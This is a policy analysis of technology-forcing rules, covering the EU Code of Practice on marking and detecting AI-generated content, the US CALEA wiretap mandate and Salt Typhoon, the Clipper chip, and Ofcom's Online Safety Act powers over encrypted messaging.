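- Metadata alone is enough for an AI system built into a closed product, such as a car's navigation system, if the output cannot leave the product.
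- Providers need not mark strictly technical output, such as engineering designs, that only a limited group of professionals inside the companies concerned will see.
- Content that a video game generates in real time and nobody records may go unmarked if marking is not feasible and players know that AI is producing it.

These exceptions are fairly narrow. Most chatbot providers should also struggle to use cost as an excuse, because Puccetti found that marking text adds little to the cost of generating it and does not noticeably lower its quality. The main limit on the duty is how well the available techniques work.

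### Whether a duty to update can force invention

One provision of the Guidelines might push technology forward. It requires providers to keep adapting their marking and detection "in a timely and proportionate manner" as the state of the art advances. A company that installed the best available watermark in 2026 cannot leave it unchanged for ten years, whereas American employers could keep working to the 1971 limit on silica dust for that long.

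This requires providers to adopt a technique once someone else has invented it. If a laboratory developed a text watermark that survived paraphrasing, and the technique became accepted practice, every provider would have to install it or something as good. But providers don't have to look for one; the Code only encourages companies to invest in research, "contingent upon their capacity and resources". A provider that succeeded would also raise the standard that it and its competitors had to meet, which gives providers little reason to hurry.

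Independent suppliers have a better motive, because the law creates customers for techniques that work. But they cannot know when regulators will decide that a technique has become the state of the art. Similar uncertainty made many independent developers of exhaust controls in California give up in the 1960s. The Commission's AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* question-and-answer page. Signatories will also share practices in a task force, so the companies that must meet the standard will help define it. Schmitz warned about the same conflict of interest in German computer security.

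The updating duty will therefore probably spread good techniques without doing much to produce them, much as the US Clean Water Act did.

The Code requires signatories to make their watermark detectors interoperable by 2 February 2027, although the drafters acknowledged that standards for this did not yet exist. This deadline is the closest thing in these rules to a technology-forcing standard. Without interoperability, someone with a suspicious photograph has to try each company's detector in turn. Providers can adopt a common interface that sends a query to the right detector, embed a public "signpost" in the content that identifies the detector to use, run a shared detection service, or use any other solution that works comparably well. The deadline looks achievable because it requires companies to agree on a system rather than make a scientific advance.

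### How the Code changed between drafts

The experts published a first draft in December 2025, a second in March 2026 and the final text on 10 June. They started from the view that no single technique was good enough. JD Supra's *EU AI Act* (2025) described the first draft as a "multilayered" approach combining metadata with watermarks. The final text kept that approach, but Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), which compares the versions, shows that many of the details changed.

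| Subject | Earlier drafts | Final Code |
|---|---|---|
| Layers of marking | Several, with the specifics left open (first draft) | At least two, but one for free-form text and for closed products |
| Fingerprinting and logging | Required "where necessary" (first draft) | Optional |
| Watermark in images, audio and video that anyone can read | Mandatory (second draft) | One of several ways to make detectors interoperable |
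| Interoperable watermark detectors | Weaker duty | Mandatory by 2 February 2027 |

Industry had pressed for flexibility. In its response to the second draft of the Code, Google called the first draft "inappropriately prescriptive and inflexible" and thought many provisions of the second still lacked a clear basis in the AI Act. Clifford Chance's *Making AI transparency work* (2026) listed the feasibility and proportionality of invisible watermarks among the unsettled questions. WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation that works with video, wanted the Code to go further on public reporting and open-weight models. The final text lets regulators request a provider's documentation but does not require the provider to publish its error rates.

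Free-form text is the main type of content for which the Code accepts a watermark alone. The exception exists because plain text cannot carry metadata, but text is also the type of content in which watermarks are weakest. A Word document or PDF needs both a watermark and signed metadata, but the metadata is lost when a reader copies the words into an email.

The drafters allowed for this weakness by letting providers restrict their text detectors to verified experts, such as researchers, journalists, fact-checkers and regulators, because they feared that doubtful results would mislead the public. This is sensible, because a lower threshold easily produces false accusations, but it may leave ordinary readers with no way to check a suspicious text. The restriction is supposed to last only until better detectors become the state of the art.

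The Code is much less specific about results than about methods. Signatories must demonstrate "low error rates", but the Code gives no figure for these and no numerical measure of effectiveness. It lists alterations that marks should withstand, including compression, cropping, paraphrasing, repeated translation, and printing and rescanning, but only as far as is technically feasible. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, notes that providers will at first rely on their own tests because there are no agreed common benchmarks.

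The companies therefore set both the criterion and the test, whereas the 1970 law did not let carmakers define and measure low emissions for themselves. In practice the Code mostly requires companies to install two kinds of marking, test them and keep records. Regulators can review the tests, and the AI Office may later endorse common benchmarks, which would bring the rules closer to a performance standard.

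### What a signature is worth

The Commission and its advisory AI Board, which represents the member states, have accepted the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Lawyers disagree about how much protection that gives. Paul Friedl, in Verfassungsblog's *The Problems with “General Purpose AI Detectability”* (2026), expected that following an approved Code would create a presumption of compliance. Gleiss Lutz's *New EU Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) argues that following the Code creates no genuine presumption, and that regulators can still find that a company following every measure has violated the Act.

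The text supports Gleiss Lutz, because the Code provides that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Signing still has large practical advantages. According to the European Commission's Guidelines, regulators will focus on whether signatories have carried out the Code's measures, and may reduce a fine because of those measures. A company that does not sign must explain how its own methods satisfy the law, should compare them with the Code measure by measure, and can expect more requests for information.

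So the Code is not quite a safe harbour for effort, but many companies will probably treat it as one. If regulators mostly check whether a signatory has installed the right kinds of mark, the signatory has little reason to find out whether those marks still work after a week on social media.

### Detection when someone is trying to deceive

Friedl thinks the Code gets several things right, including the two layers and the continual testing, but his main complaint is that it does too little about deliberate deception. He describes a "detection dilemma" in which a detector becomes easier to defeat as more people can use it. A forger with unlimited access can alter an image slightly, check it, and repeat until the detector finds nothing. The Code makes detectors for images, audio and video free to the public by default, and Friedl argues that determined deceivers have the most to gain in these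 formats.

The Code encourages providers to limit how many queries a user can make, which slows this kind of trial and error. But it guarantees unlimited free access to media organisations, researchers and civil society groups, and a deceiver could pose as one of them. Restricting access further would defeat another purpose of the law, which is to let people who see artificial content find out that it is artificial. It is hard to see how any rule could fully serve both aims.

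Friedl also objects that forensic detection is optional. If someone strips the marks from a video, or makes it with a system that never added any, forensic traces are all that is left to detect. He accepts that forensic tools are currently unreliable, but argues that large AI companies know their own models' traces best and could help build better tools. The drafters left forensic detection optional because they considered the methods too immature to meet the Act's quality requirements.

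That is a good reason not to rely on forensic results today, but it does not justify asking so little of the companies best placed to improve them. A best-endeavours duty, like the one Ofcom can impose, would make these companies work on the technology without requiring them to succeed. The Commission reads Article 50(2) as containing no such duty.

More broadly, Friedl criticises Article 50(2) for imposing one technical fix on problems as different as election disinformation, fraud and low-quality filler. He would prefer a permanent forum, led by regulators, that would require AI companies, platforms and researchers to work together and regularly revisit who should have access to which detectors. The Code's task force is a voluntary version of such a forum.

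### What reaches the viewer

Marks are useful only if they survive until someone looks for them. In October 2025, before the duty applied, The Washington Post made a fake video with OpenAI's Sora, which attached signed metadata, and uploaded it to eight social media platforms. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was artificial, and viewers had to open the description to find out. The same month, the publication Indicator reported that it had posted more than 500 AI-generated images and videos on several large platforms, which labelled about 30% of them.

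These results suggest that much of the failure occurs after the AI company has marked the content. Article 50(2) does not address this, because it binds the providers of AI systems and not platforms that only host their output. The European Commission strongly encourages platforms to preserve marks. The EU's Digital Services Act also requires very large platforms to reduce the risks that artificial content creates. Marks can help them do so, but this duty is much less specific than a requirement to display a label.

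EU legislators postponed the marking duty to 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market in August, in the same amending law that delayed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. This four-month deferral is short compared with the five or six extra years that American carmakers received. By 18 November, 103 organisations had signed the Code's section for providers, according to the European Commission's list (2026). They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The image generator Midjourney and the Chinese developer DeepSeek are not on the list, though the law applies to all providers that offer their systems in the EU, wherever they are based.

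The list records companies' promises, but not which marks each company has deployed or how often those marks survive. The 2025 tests offer a rough baseline for judging deployment and survival. If the law is to produce real capability, the share of AI-generated posts that viewers can identify must rise well above 30%. Even then, the improvement could not be attributed entirely to the law, because Sora was already attaching signed metadata ten months before the duty began.

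California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, avoids the hardest technical problem by leaving out text. The 2024 statute requires providers of generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users to offer a free detection tool, give users the option of a visible label, and embed a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio. The disclosure must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as technically feasible. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, moved the starting date from January to August 2026 and added duties for other companies. From 2027, large platforms must show users the origin data they find in content and must not knowingly remove it. From 2028, makers of cameras and phones must let users embed such data in what they record, which could help people prove that a picture is real.

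China has gone furthest in involving platforms. Under measures in force since September 2025, AI providers must add visible or audible labels to content that could mislead people and put a hidden label in the file's metadata, while watermarks are only encouraged. Users must declare AI-generated content when they post it. Platforms must check each file and label it as AI-generated if the metadata confirms it, as possibly AI-generated if only the user has declared it, or as suspected if the platform itself detects traces of AI. The "suspected" label lets platforms use imperfect forensic detection without presenting a doubtful result as proof.

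## Wiretap capability in US telephone networks

In 1994, the US Congress required telephone companies to keep their networks open to court-ordered wiretaps. The companies had helped police listen to calls for decades, but new equipment was making wiretaps harder. The requirement was still technically easier to meet than the laws on marking AI content, which depend on techniques that are still unreliable.

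On the old network, police with a court order could tap the copper wires between a suspect's home and the local exchange, because every call the suspect made or received passed along them. With computer-controlled switches, a suspect could forward calls to another number, and the switch redirected them before they reached the wires. Mobile phones had no such wires, so the carrier had to copy calls inside its own network, which could handle only a limited number of intercepts at once.

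The FBI gave Congress 183 examples of authorised surveillance that technical obstacles had wholly or partly blocked. Most arose from the limited capacity of mobile networks and from features such as call forwarding and call waiting, as Judge David Tatel recounted in *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2000). Congress responded by passing the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) to preserve the access police already had.

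### What the statute requires

Section 103 of the U.S. Congress' *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (1994) lists what a carrier's network must be able to do when the government has a court order or other lawful authority:

1. Isolate one subscriber's communications and let the government intercept them, without picking up anyone else's.
2. Provide "call-identifying information", such as the numbers of the two parties, if it is reasonably available to the carrier.
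3. Deliver both to a place outside the carrier's premises.
4. Do all this unobtrusively, while protecting communications that the order does not cover.

These requirements are close to a performance standard. The section bars law enforcement from dictating the design of any equipment or forbidding any feature. It also exempts "information services" such as email from the requirements.

Under the most important exclusion, a carrier does not have to decrypt a customer's messages, or ensure that the government can, unless the carrier supplied the encryption and holds the information needed to undo it. The duty therefore does not cover end-to-end encryption, under which only the sender and recipient can read a message. Engineers did not know how to give the government access to such messages safely.

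Under the safe harbour in section 107, a carrier that follows a published industry standard counts as complying with section 103. This protection is much firmer than what signatories get from the EU's code on AI content. The telephone industry may write the technical standard itself, in consultation with law enforcement. Anyone who considers the standard deficient may ask the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the industry, to set a better one. If no standard exists, carriers may still launch new services, but they remain bound by section 103.

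The same section lets the FCC extend a carrier's deadline by up to two years at a time if compliance is "not reasonably achievable" with the technology available in the period. Under Section 108, a court may order a carrier to comply only if available technology makes compliance reasonably achievable, or would have done so "if timely action had been taken". A carrier therefore cannot escape an order if its own delay caused its inability to comply. Whether delay was the cause is probably easier to judge than good faith, which gave the EPA so much trouble in Chrysler's case. A carrier that defies an order faces a penalty of up to $10,000 a day.

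Under section 109, who pays for modifications depends on the age of the equipment. The government may pay to modify equipment that carriers installed by 1 January 1995. If it does not pay, that equipment counts as compliant until the carrier replaces or significantly upgrades it. Carriers pay for newer equipment themselves, unless the FCC finds that compliance is not reasonably achievable after weighing the effects on telephone bills, privacy and the carrier's finances, among other factors. In that case, the government must either cover the extra cost or accept the equipment as it is. Congress authorised $500 million for these payments and gave carriers four years, until October 1998, to comply.

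### The dispute over the standard

The Telecommunications Industry Association, a standards body, published its interim standard, J-STD-025, in December 1997. One carrier later told government auditors that suppliers generally needed 18 to 24 months to develop wiretap software. To meet the October 1998 deadline, suppliers would have needed a standard by April 1997 at the latest.

The Justice Department and the FBI asked the FCC to add nine capabilities, which became known as the punch list. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a privacy group, wanted two capabilities removed. One gave police the location of the antenna a mobile phone used at the start and end of a call. The other covered data that travels in packets. A packet carries both an address and a piece of the message, so police authorized to see only the address might receive the message too.

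The FCC's *Third Report and Order* (1999) kept all of J-STD-025 and added six of the nine punch-list items. Industry and privacy groups challenged four of the six, along with the location and packet requirements. In August 2000 the D.C. Circuit struck down the four items but upheld the location and packet requirements.

The court based its decision largely on the FCC's failure to give reasons. Congress had let the industry write the standard first, so the FCC had to identify what was deficient before changing it. The FCC also had to use cost-effective methods. It had relied on software suppliers' estimates of $916 million for the core standard and $414 million for the punch list, and called the additional costs "not so exorbitant" as to rule the items out. When the judges asked whether an increase of 90% would have been too much, the FCC's lawyer replied, "I suppose it is a line-drawing exercise."

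Privacy raised a harder problem. One punch-list item required carriers to extract every digit a suspect dialled after a call connected. Some of those digits are telephone numbers, as when someone uses a calling card, but others are bank account numbers, voicemail passwords or prescription numbers. Police need a warrant based on probable cause to listen to a call, but an officer can obtain the numbers a suspect dials just by certifying that they are likely to be relevant to an investigation. The FCC acknowledged that carriers could not separate the two kinds of digits, but required carriers to hand over all the digits anyway. Tatel pointed out that the FCC had rejected ways of protecting privacy because they would burden the police, and had not claimed that they were technically infeasible.

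In April 2002 the FCC (2002) reconsidered the four capabilities that the litigation had delayed, found that CALEA authorised them all, and required them again.

### Extensions and payments

The FCC had already moved the deadline for newer equipment to June 2000 because suppliers had nothing that let carriers meet even the industry's own standard. From 2000 the FBI supported further extensions if carriers told it when they would upgrade each switch and did not delay the work in areas that mattered most to police. About 1,400 carriers applied for extra time until June 2002, 607 until June 2004 and about 400 until June 2006.

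The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General found in *The Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2006) that the FBI had by then spent about $450 million, nearly all of it on licences from equipment manufacturers that let carriers use wiretap software free of charge. But carriers still had to activate the software, and many would not do so on older switches until the government paid for that too. Its earlier report, *Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2004), reported that more than nine years after the law passed, the FBI had not made an agreement with any carrier to deploy the software at priority locations.

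In 2005 two carriers agreed to activate the software on 1,825 switches for $4.5 million, or about $2,500 a switch. The total was about 1% of what the FBI had spent on software. Negotiations with other carriers went less well, and one asked for $170 million, which the FBI considered completely unjustified. Congress took back more than $40 million of the remaining money in 2007, which ended plans for further agreements.

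### How many switches worked

Nobody knew how many switches complied, because CALEA did not require carriers to report it. The estimates differ widely:

| Source | Equipment | Share of switches |
|---|---|---|
| FBI estimate, as of 2006 | Landline | 10–20% |
| FBI estimate, as of 2006 | Mobile, installed before 1995 | About 50% |
| FBI estimate, as of 2006 | Mobile, installed after 1995 | About 90% |
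| Interviews with five landline carriers | 4,135 older switches | 39% |
| Interviews with five landline carriers | 1,285 newer switches | 100% |
| Interviews with three mobile carriers | 872 newer switches | 100% |
| FBI survey of 258 carriers, December 2005 | 3,858 switches of all kinds | 60% |

The FBI's landline figure is weak evidence of compliance. Carriers had supplied plans for 80 to 85% of landline switches when they asked for more time, and the FBI assumed that the rest complied because no carrier had requested extensions for them. The auditors could not vouch for this method, since even the FCC did not know how many carriers existed.

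The survey is more informative because it shows what was missing. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2008) reported that 1,530 of the switches could not produce a compliant wiretap. Carriers had not installed the software on 169 of these and had not activated it on another 151. The other 1,210 had working software, but their staff had not been trained to use it or had not otherwise made it available to police. A check only for installed and activated software would have passed all 1,210.

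The interviews suggest that the payment clause slowed the work on old equipment. All five landline carriers claimed full compliance on their newer switches, where they had to pay for the work themselves. On older switches, where they lost nothing by waiting and might receive federal money, most had not finished, and one had activated the wiretap capability on none of its 1,900. However, the clause also spared carriers the expense of modifying equipment they would soon replace.

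By 2006 the FBI had never asked a court to enforce the law. An industry representative took this as proof that the police had never lost important evidence because of a carrier's failure. Local police said that they did not seek a wiretap order when they knew the carrier could not carry it out, and that a court hearing three months later would not help an investigation that needed the wiretap immediately. The FBI said it had nothing to enforce, because older equipment counted as compliant and extensions covered newer equipment.

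CALEA nevertheless produced real capability. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General concluded that the law had greatly shortened the time needed to start a wiretap, mostly on mobile networks, where police by then carried out almost 90% of their intercepts. Few carriers would have built these features without a law, because customers do not pay extra for a telephone network that police can tap, and carriers told the auditors that the groups writing commercial standards gave wiretaps a low priority.

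But engineers already knew how to copy a call inside a switch, so CALEA did not force an invention comparable to the three-way catalyst. Carriers, manufacturers and the government spent most of the delay arguing about which information police should receive, writing the software and deciding who would pay for it.

### Broadband and internet calls

CALEA covered telephone companies, but people were starting to make calls over the internet. In 2005 the FCC extended the law to companies that provide broadband over their own networks and to internet telephone services that connect to ordinary phone numbers. The agency relied on a clause covering services that replace a substantial part of local telephone service, according to the FCC's *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems From Cybersecurity Threats* (2025). In 2006 the FCC's *Second Report and Order and Memorandum Opinion and Order*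 again left the technical standards to industry unless someone filed a petition calling them deficient.

The FBI had reason to dislike this arrangement. It had only one vote in each standards group, and in 2003 it stopped actively helping to write the standard for wireless broadband after the group had rejected its proposals several times. Some carriers adopted the standard anyway because it was the only official one. The FBI wanted companies to have to show why a capability was infeasible, instead of the police having to show why they needed it.

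A safe harbour tied to an industry standard gives carriers certainty and uses the knowledge of the people who build networks. It also protects a carrier whose equipment meets the standard, even if that equipment does not give police what they need. CALEA partly corrects for this by allowing petitions to the FCC, though resolving the J-STD-025 dispute that way took four years.

### The Salt Typhoon intrusions

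In September 2024 the public learned that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese government, had broken into several American telecommunications companies. Two months later the FBI and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, confirmed that the hackers had stolen customers' call records and compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. The hackers had also copied some information that US law enforcement had requested under court orders. Nextgov's *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025) reported that the hackers had breached at least nine companies and the systems that handle wiretap requests.

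The official statements therefore establish that the hackers obtained information connected with court-ordered surveillance, but not that they took control of wiretap equipment or used it to listen to calls. Stolen records of surveillance requests could still do serious harm by themselves, since they might reveal to a foreign government which of its agents the FBI was watching.

CALEA is only partly to blame. The FCC found that the hackers had used publicly known vulnerabilities and other avoidable weaknesses, and carriers would keep call records for billing even without the law. But CALEA requires every carrier to maintain a way to intercept its subscribers' calls, and an attacker gains more by breaking into that system than into an ordinary part of the network.

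The statute has much less detail on protecting this access than on providing it. Section 105 requires carriers to ensure that interceptions within their "switching premises" can start only with lawful authority and the active involvement of an employee. In January 2025 the FCC ruled that this section obliges carriers to secure their networks against all unlawful interception. The FCC thought carriers were unlikely to comply without basic precautions such as changing default passwords and requiring more than a password to log in. It also proposed rules that would require a wide range of communications companies to adopt cybersecurity plans.

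In November 2025, after a change of administration, the FCC voted two to one to withdraw both the ruling and the proposal. The majority argued that section 105 covers only switching premises and live interception, not a company's entire network or stored data, and that the FCC could not enforce its reading without first making rules. It preferred voluntary cooperation, and pointed out that carriers had already agreed to fix known vulnerabilities faster and tighten access to their systems. In their *Joint Statement on FCC Rescinding Declaratory Ruling on CALEA* (2025), the trade associations USTelecom, CTIA and NCTA welcomed the vote and called the January ruling counterproductive.

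In her dissent, *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez* (2025), Gomez read section 105 as imposing a duty to provide security and argued that promises without penalties would not stop hackers working for a foreign state. She wrote that the intrusions would not have happened if voluntary cooperation were enough.

The majority's reading of "switching premises" was more convincing, because those words do not easily cover a company's email and billing systems. But its complaint that the ruling was rushed and vague was a reason to consult the public and write clearer rules, which Gomez had proposed and her colleagues declined to do.

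### The Clipper chip

In April 1993, eighteen months before CALEA became law, the White House announced a different plan for preserving wiretaps. The Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency had designed, would encrypt telephone calls while still allowing government access. Each chip had its own key, and two federal agencies would each hold half of it, an arrangement called key escrow. Police with legal authority could collect both halves and decrypt the calls.

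With each call, the chip sent a small block of data containing the key to that call in a form that only the government could unlock. The receiving chip checked the block and would not decrypt the call if the check failed. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that this check was too weak. By trial and error, a user could produce a false block that passed the check but was useless to police, and so use the government's strong encryption without giving it access to the call. This was too slow to be convenient for ordinary phone calls, and designers could have strengthened the check, so the flaw alone did not cause the chip to fail.

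Clipper also had few customers. Its encryption method was secret, so outside experts could not examine it freely, and foreign customers had little reason to buy telephones that the US government could unlock. Its use was voluntary, and anyone with something to hide could use encryption software instead. Civil liberties groups and much of the computer industry opposed it. The government had abandoned the chip by 1996, but it promoted other forms of key escrow for some time afterwards.

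CALEA relied on carriers, which owned the switches and had little interest in defeating a wiretap. Clipper needed the cooperation of the people whose calls police might want to hear, and it would have created a store of keys at least as attractive to foreign spies as the carriers' surveillance records. CALEA spared the telephone companies this problem by exempting encryption. The British and Australian governments later gained powers to seek access to encrypted services.

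## Access to encrypted messages in the United Kingdom and Australia

CALEA never required American telephone companies to decrypt messages for which they had no key. That exemption covered little in 1994, but WhatsApp, Signal and Apple's iMessage now use end-to-end encryption by default. The United Kingdom and Australia have passed laws that can apply to such services. Police and child-protection bodies say that companies could comply without making their other users less safe, but most cryptographers disagree.

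### Whether safe access is possible

In 2018 two technical officials at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, suggested a way to read a suspect's messages without breaking the encryption. A messaging company runs the directory that tells each phone which encryption keys to use. Under a warrant, the company could add the police to a conversation as a hidden participant and stop the app from announcing them. It would have to do this separately for each suspect, so there would be no central store of keys for a spy to steal, unlike with the Clipper chip.

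Cryptographers object that this works only if the company can send its customers' phones false information about who is in a conversation. Software that can do this can be used against any customer, and a dishonest employee or a foreign government might gain control of it. The Salt Typhoon hackers stole information about court-ordered surveillance, which showed that surveillance systems attract capable attackers.

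Finding child abuse images is a different problem, because investigators do not know in advance whose messages to check. The usual proposal is client-side scanning, which checks content on the user's own device before the app encrypts it or after the app decrypts it. A typical design works like this:

1. A child-protection organisation turns each known abuse image into a "hash", a short fingerprint that barely changes if someone resizes or compresses the picture.
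2. Before the app encrypts a picture, it calculates the picture's hash and compares it with the list.
3. If the hashes match, the app blocks the picture or reports it, depending on the design.
4. If they do not match, the app encrypts the picture and sends it as usual.

An AI classifier can look for new abuse images that are not on any list, but it makes more mistakes.

The best argument for scanning messages for known images of child abuse is that it reveals almost nothing about innocent people. The company learns only that a picture matched a known image, and it still cannot read anyone's conversations. These images can circulate for decades. Without scanning, an encrypted service has to rely mostly on reports from users, and the people trading the images will not report them.

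Opponents reply that end-to-end encryption is supposed to keep everyone but the sender and recipient from learning anything about a message, and that a scanner that reports to a third party defeats that purpose wherever it runs. Users also cannot tell what a list of hashes represents. A government could demand that the list include a political cartoon, and phones would search for that too. Putting the scanner on every phone also lets offenders study it and alter pictures until it no longer detects them.

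In August 2021 Apple announced a careful form of scanning, in which iPhones would check photos before uploading them to iCloud, its storage service, and would alert human reviewers only after about 30 matches. Within weeks, researchers had extracted an early version of the matching program from Apple's software and produced pairs of different images with the same hash. Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022. It later said that scanning would create new openings for data thieves and could lead to demands to search for other content.

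Engineers can build a scanner, but nobody has shown how to build one without giving someone a new way to inspect private messages. Whether the technology is "feasible" therefore depends on whether the law also requires companies to keep their current security, and British law is vague about this.

### Section 121 of the Online Safety Act

Section 121 of the UK's Online Safety Act 2023 gives Ofcom a dormant power to order an online service to deal with terrorism content or child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA) content. Ofcom can use it only once a minister has published "minimum standards of accuracy" for detection tools. Ofcom's ordinary codes of practice may not recommend automated scanning of private messages, so section 121 is its main way to reach such messages. Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology, Annexes 1-3* (2026) describes two kinds of order,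 both known as Technology Notices.

| | Order to use accredited technology | Order to develop or source technology |
|---|---|---|
| Content | CSEA content in public or private; terrorism content in public only | CSEA content in public or private |
| What must exist first | The published standards, and a tool that Ofcom or its appointee has accredited against them | The published standards |
| What the company must do | Use the tool | Use its best endeavours to find or create a tool that meets the standards |
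| Time allowed | A reasonable period to comply, after which the order can last up to 36 months | A reasonable period for each step, given the company's size and the state of the technology |

Before giving either order, Ofcom must obtain a report from an outside expert, send the company a warning notice and let it respond. Ofcom must also conclude that the order is necessary and proportionate. If it wants to require a particular tool, it must weigh the risks to free expression, privacy and journalists' sources, and consider whether less intrusive measures would significantly reduce the illegal content. A company that disobeys can be fined up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

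While Parliament debated the bill, WhatsApp and Signal said they would not weaken their encryption to comply. On 6 September 2023 Lord Parkinson, the minister in charge of the bill in the House of Lords, told peers that Ofcom could issue a notice only where technically feasible, and only for technology that met the accuracy standards. The government had not changed the bill, as the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, pointed out that week, although newspapers reported his statement as a retreat.

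The assurance was not written into the statute as a limit. Ofcom notes that the Act does not require it to consider technical feasibility before giving a notice, though it has committed to do so in its guidance. Ofcom must have regard to that guidance but can revise it. Messaging companies therefore have weaker protection than American telephone carriers or providers of AI systems in the EU, who are protected by feasibility clauses in the law itself.

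However, an order to use accredited technology automatically requires the company to make any changes to its service that the technology needs to work effectively, although the Act's explanatory notes say that these changes must be proportionate. Ofcom's draft guidance said that feasibility should take account of how a service is configured. In their consultation response, Shurson, Keenan and O Floinn asked Ofcom to explain what this meant for end-to-end encrypted services. If Ofcom takes an app's design as given, scanning is not feasible because the company cannot read the messages, but client-side scanning becomes feasible for almost any messaging app if Ofcom can require a redesign.

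The order to develop technology comes closer to technology forcing, because it can apply when no suitable tool exists. But a company that only has to use its best endeavours is excused if it honestly tries and fails, and a company that considers the goal impossible has little reason to succeed. If it did succeed, it might also be ordered to use what it had built. Shurson and colleagues thought the guidance should cover in much more detail what happens after a company complies with an order to develop technology.

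### What Ofcom has built

Ofcom consulted on the accuracy standards from December 2024 to March 2025. It received more than 800 responses, 782 of them through a campaign in defence of encryption by the Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation (Ofcom, 2026). In May 2026 it sent its advice to the government, recommending that assessors audit each tool using evidence from its developer.

Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology, Annex 10* (2026) contains the draft standards. They cover technical performance, fairness, robustness and maintainability. For each question, an assessor awards five points for robust and comprehensive evidence, one point for evidence with notable limitations, and none for missing or misleading evidence. The assessor then converts the points to scores out of 100. A tool needs at least 80 for its performance metrics, 40 for every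 other objective and 60 for each of the four areas. The overall score, which must also reach 60, is:

overall = 0.3 × performance + 0.3 × fairness + 0.3 × robustness + 0.1 × maintainability

These scores mostly measure the quality of the evidence. Developers must report their tool's false positive rate, the share of legal items it wrongly flags, but the draft "minimum standards of accuracy" set no maximum for that rate and no minimum level of accuracy. The EU's code on AI content similarly requires low error rates without giving a figure.

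Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology, Annexes 8-9* (2026) lists five sample questions on performance metrics. A developer would need full marks on at least four to reach the pass mark of 80. Full marks on the main question, about overall performance, require independent verification of the results. But a developer could score nothing on that question and still pass with full marks on the other four. Ofcom could prevent this by making the main question compulsory, and it may change the questions.

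### Why independent testing matters

Suppose people send 10 million images through a service, and 100 of them are illegal. A tool with a false positive rate of 0.1% sounds accurate, but it would produce:

false flags = 0.001 × (10,000,000 − 100) ≈ 10,000

Even if the tool also caught all 100 illegal images, about 99% of the images it flagged would be legal. The Act lets companies combine a tool with human moderators, who could correct many of these mistakes, but only by looking at thousands of private pictures. To cut the false flags to about 100, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.001%. Tools that match against known illegal images can get much closer to that rate than classifiers that look for new ones.

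Small differences in the error rate therefore matter greatly, and measuring them takes a large test. If a tool makes no mistakes on 300,000 legal images, a tester can be about 95% confident that its false positive rate is below one in 100,000. A perfect result on 3,000 images would show only that the rate is below about one in 1,000, which could still mean nearly 10,000 false flags.

Ofcom had considered testing tools itself, or appointing someone else to do so, but it decided against making this part of the standards for now. MLex reported that Ofcom had legal, technical and cost concerns. The consultancy PUBLIC had estimated the costs in Ofcom's *Technology Notices Accreditation Feasibility Study* (2025):

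| | Audits only | Audits and independent testing |
|---|---|---|
| First year | £233,000 to £1.8 million | £1.2 million to £9.3 million |
| Each later year of accreditation | £146,000 to £628,000 | £340,000 to £1.1 million |

Cost is the weakest of these reasons, because even £9.3 million is a small fraction of the $500 million that the US Congress authorised for wiretap upgrades, and a faulty tool could affect tens of millions of people. The legal obstacle is more serious because very few organisations are allowed to handle child abuse images. PUBLIC found that testing on them would require formal agreements and a tightly controlled site. It also warned that testing might discourage developers from applying.

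But a tester needs illegal images only to measure how many of them a tool misses. The tester can measure false positives with legal images, provided they include difficult cases such as adult pornography and family photographs of children at the beach. Ofcom could have started with this cheaper and simpler test, which covers the one measurement it requires every developer to report.

Ofcom's reasoning also supports independent testing. Some respondents wanted all developers to test their tools on the same databases. Ofcom replied in *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology, Annex 7* (2026) that it would have no straightforward way to know whether developers had run those tests honestly. It will have the same problem with the results developers submit for the audits, except where someone independent has verified them.

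According to the same document, accreditation does not assess how a tool performs, or what risks it creates, in a particular setting such as an end-to-end encrypted service. Ofcom intends to consider this when it decides whether to give a particular company a notice, and may then commission compatibility tests. This order is reasonable because Ofcom will not know at the accreditation stage which service might have to use the tool. However, a tool that has only worked on unencrypted posts could be accredited and then cited in an argument about encrypted messages. When respondents raised technical limits, including the difficulty of analysing live video, Ofcom acknowledged that suitable technology "may not currently exist" and said it did not yet need to decide.

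### Whether Ofcom has used the power

The official record contradicts some bloggers' claims that Ofcom has already issued a Technology Notice. Ofcom reported that this part of the Act was still inactive at the end of 2025. In May 2026 the accuracy standards were only advice to the government, so Ofcom could not lawfully have issued a notice of either kind. The government published the final standards on 4 September 2026, according to its notice *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026).

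Ofcom probably will not order a company to use a particular tool soon, because the tool must first be accredited. PUBLIC estimated that Ofcom would need 6 to 14 months to set up the accreditation scheme and 4 to 9 months to accredit a tool. If that work began in September 2026, the first tool would be accredited between July 2027 and August 2028. An order to develop technology does not require an accredited tool, so Ofcom could issue one sooner, but the official record shows no sign that it has.

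A notice to one provider might achieve little. Index on Censorship's *Breaking Encryption is Legally Unworkable* (2025) draws on a legal opinion by the barrister Matthew Ryder, who argued that offenders would move to another app. Ofcom would then probably have to give notices to every provider, which the campaign group fears would end encrypted messaging in the UK. Under Ofcom's guidance, though, a notice to one service does not mean that a similar service should get one too. But if Ryder is right about offenders, Ofcom will have to choose between a notice that is easy to avoid and a much wider intrusion.

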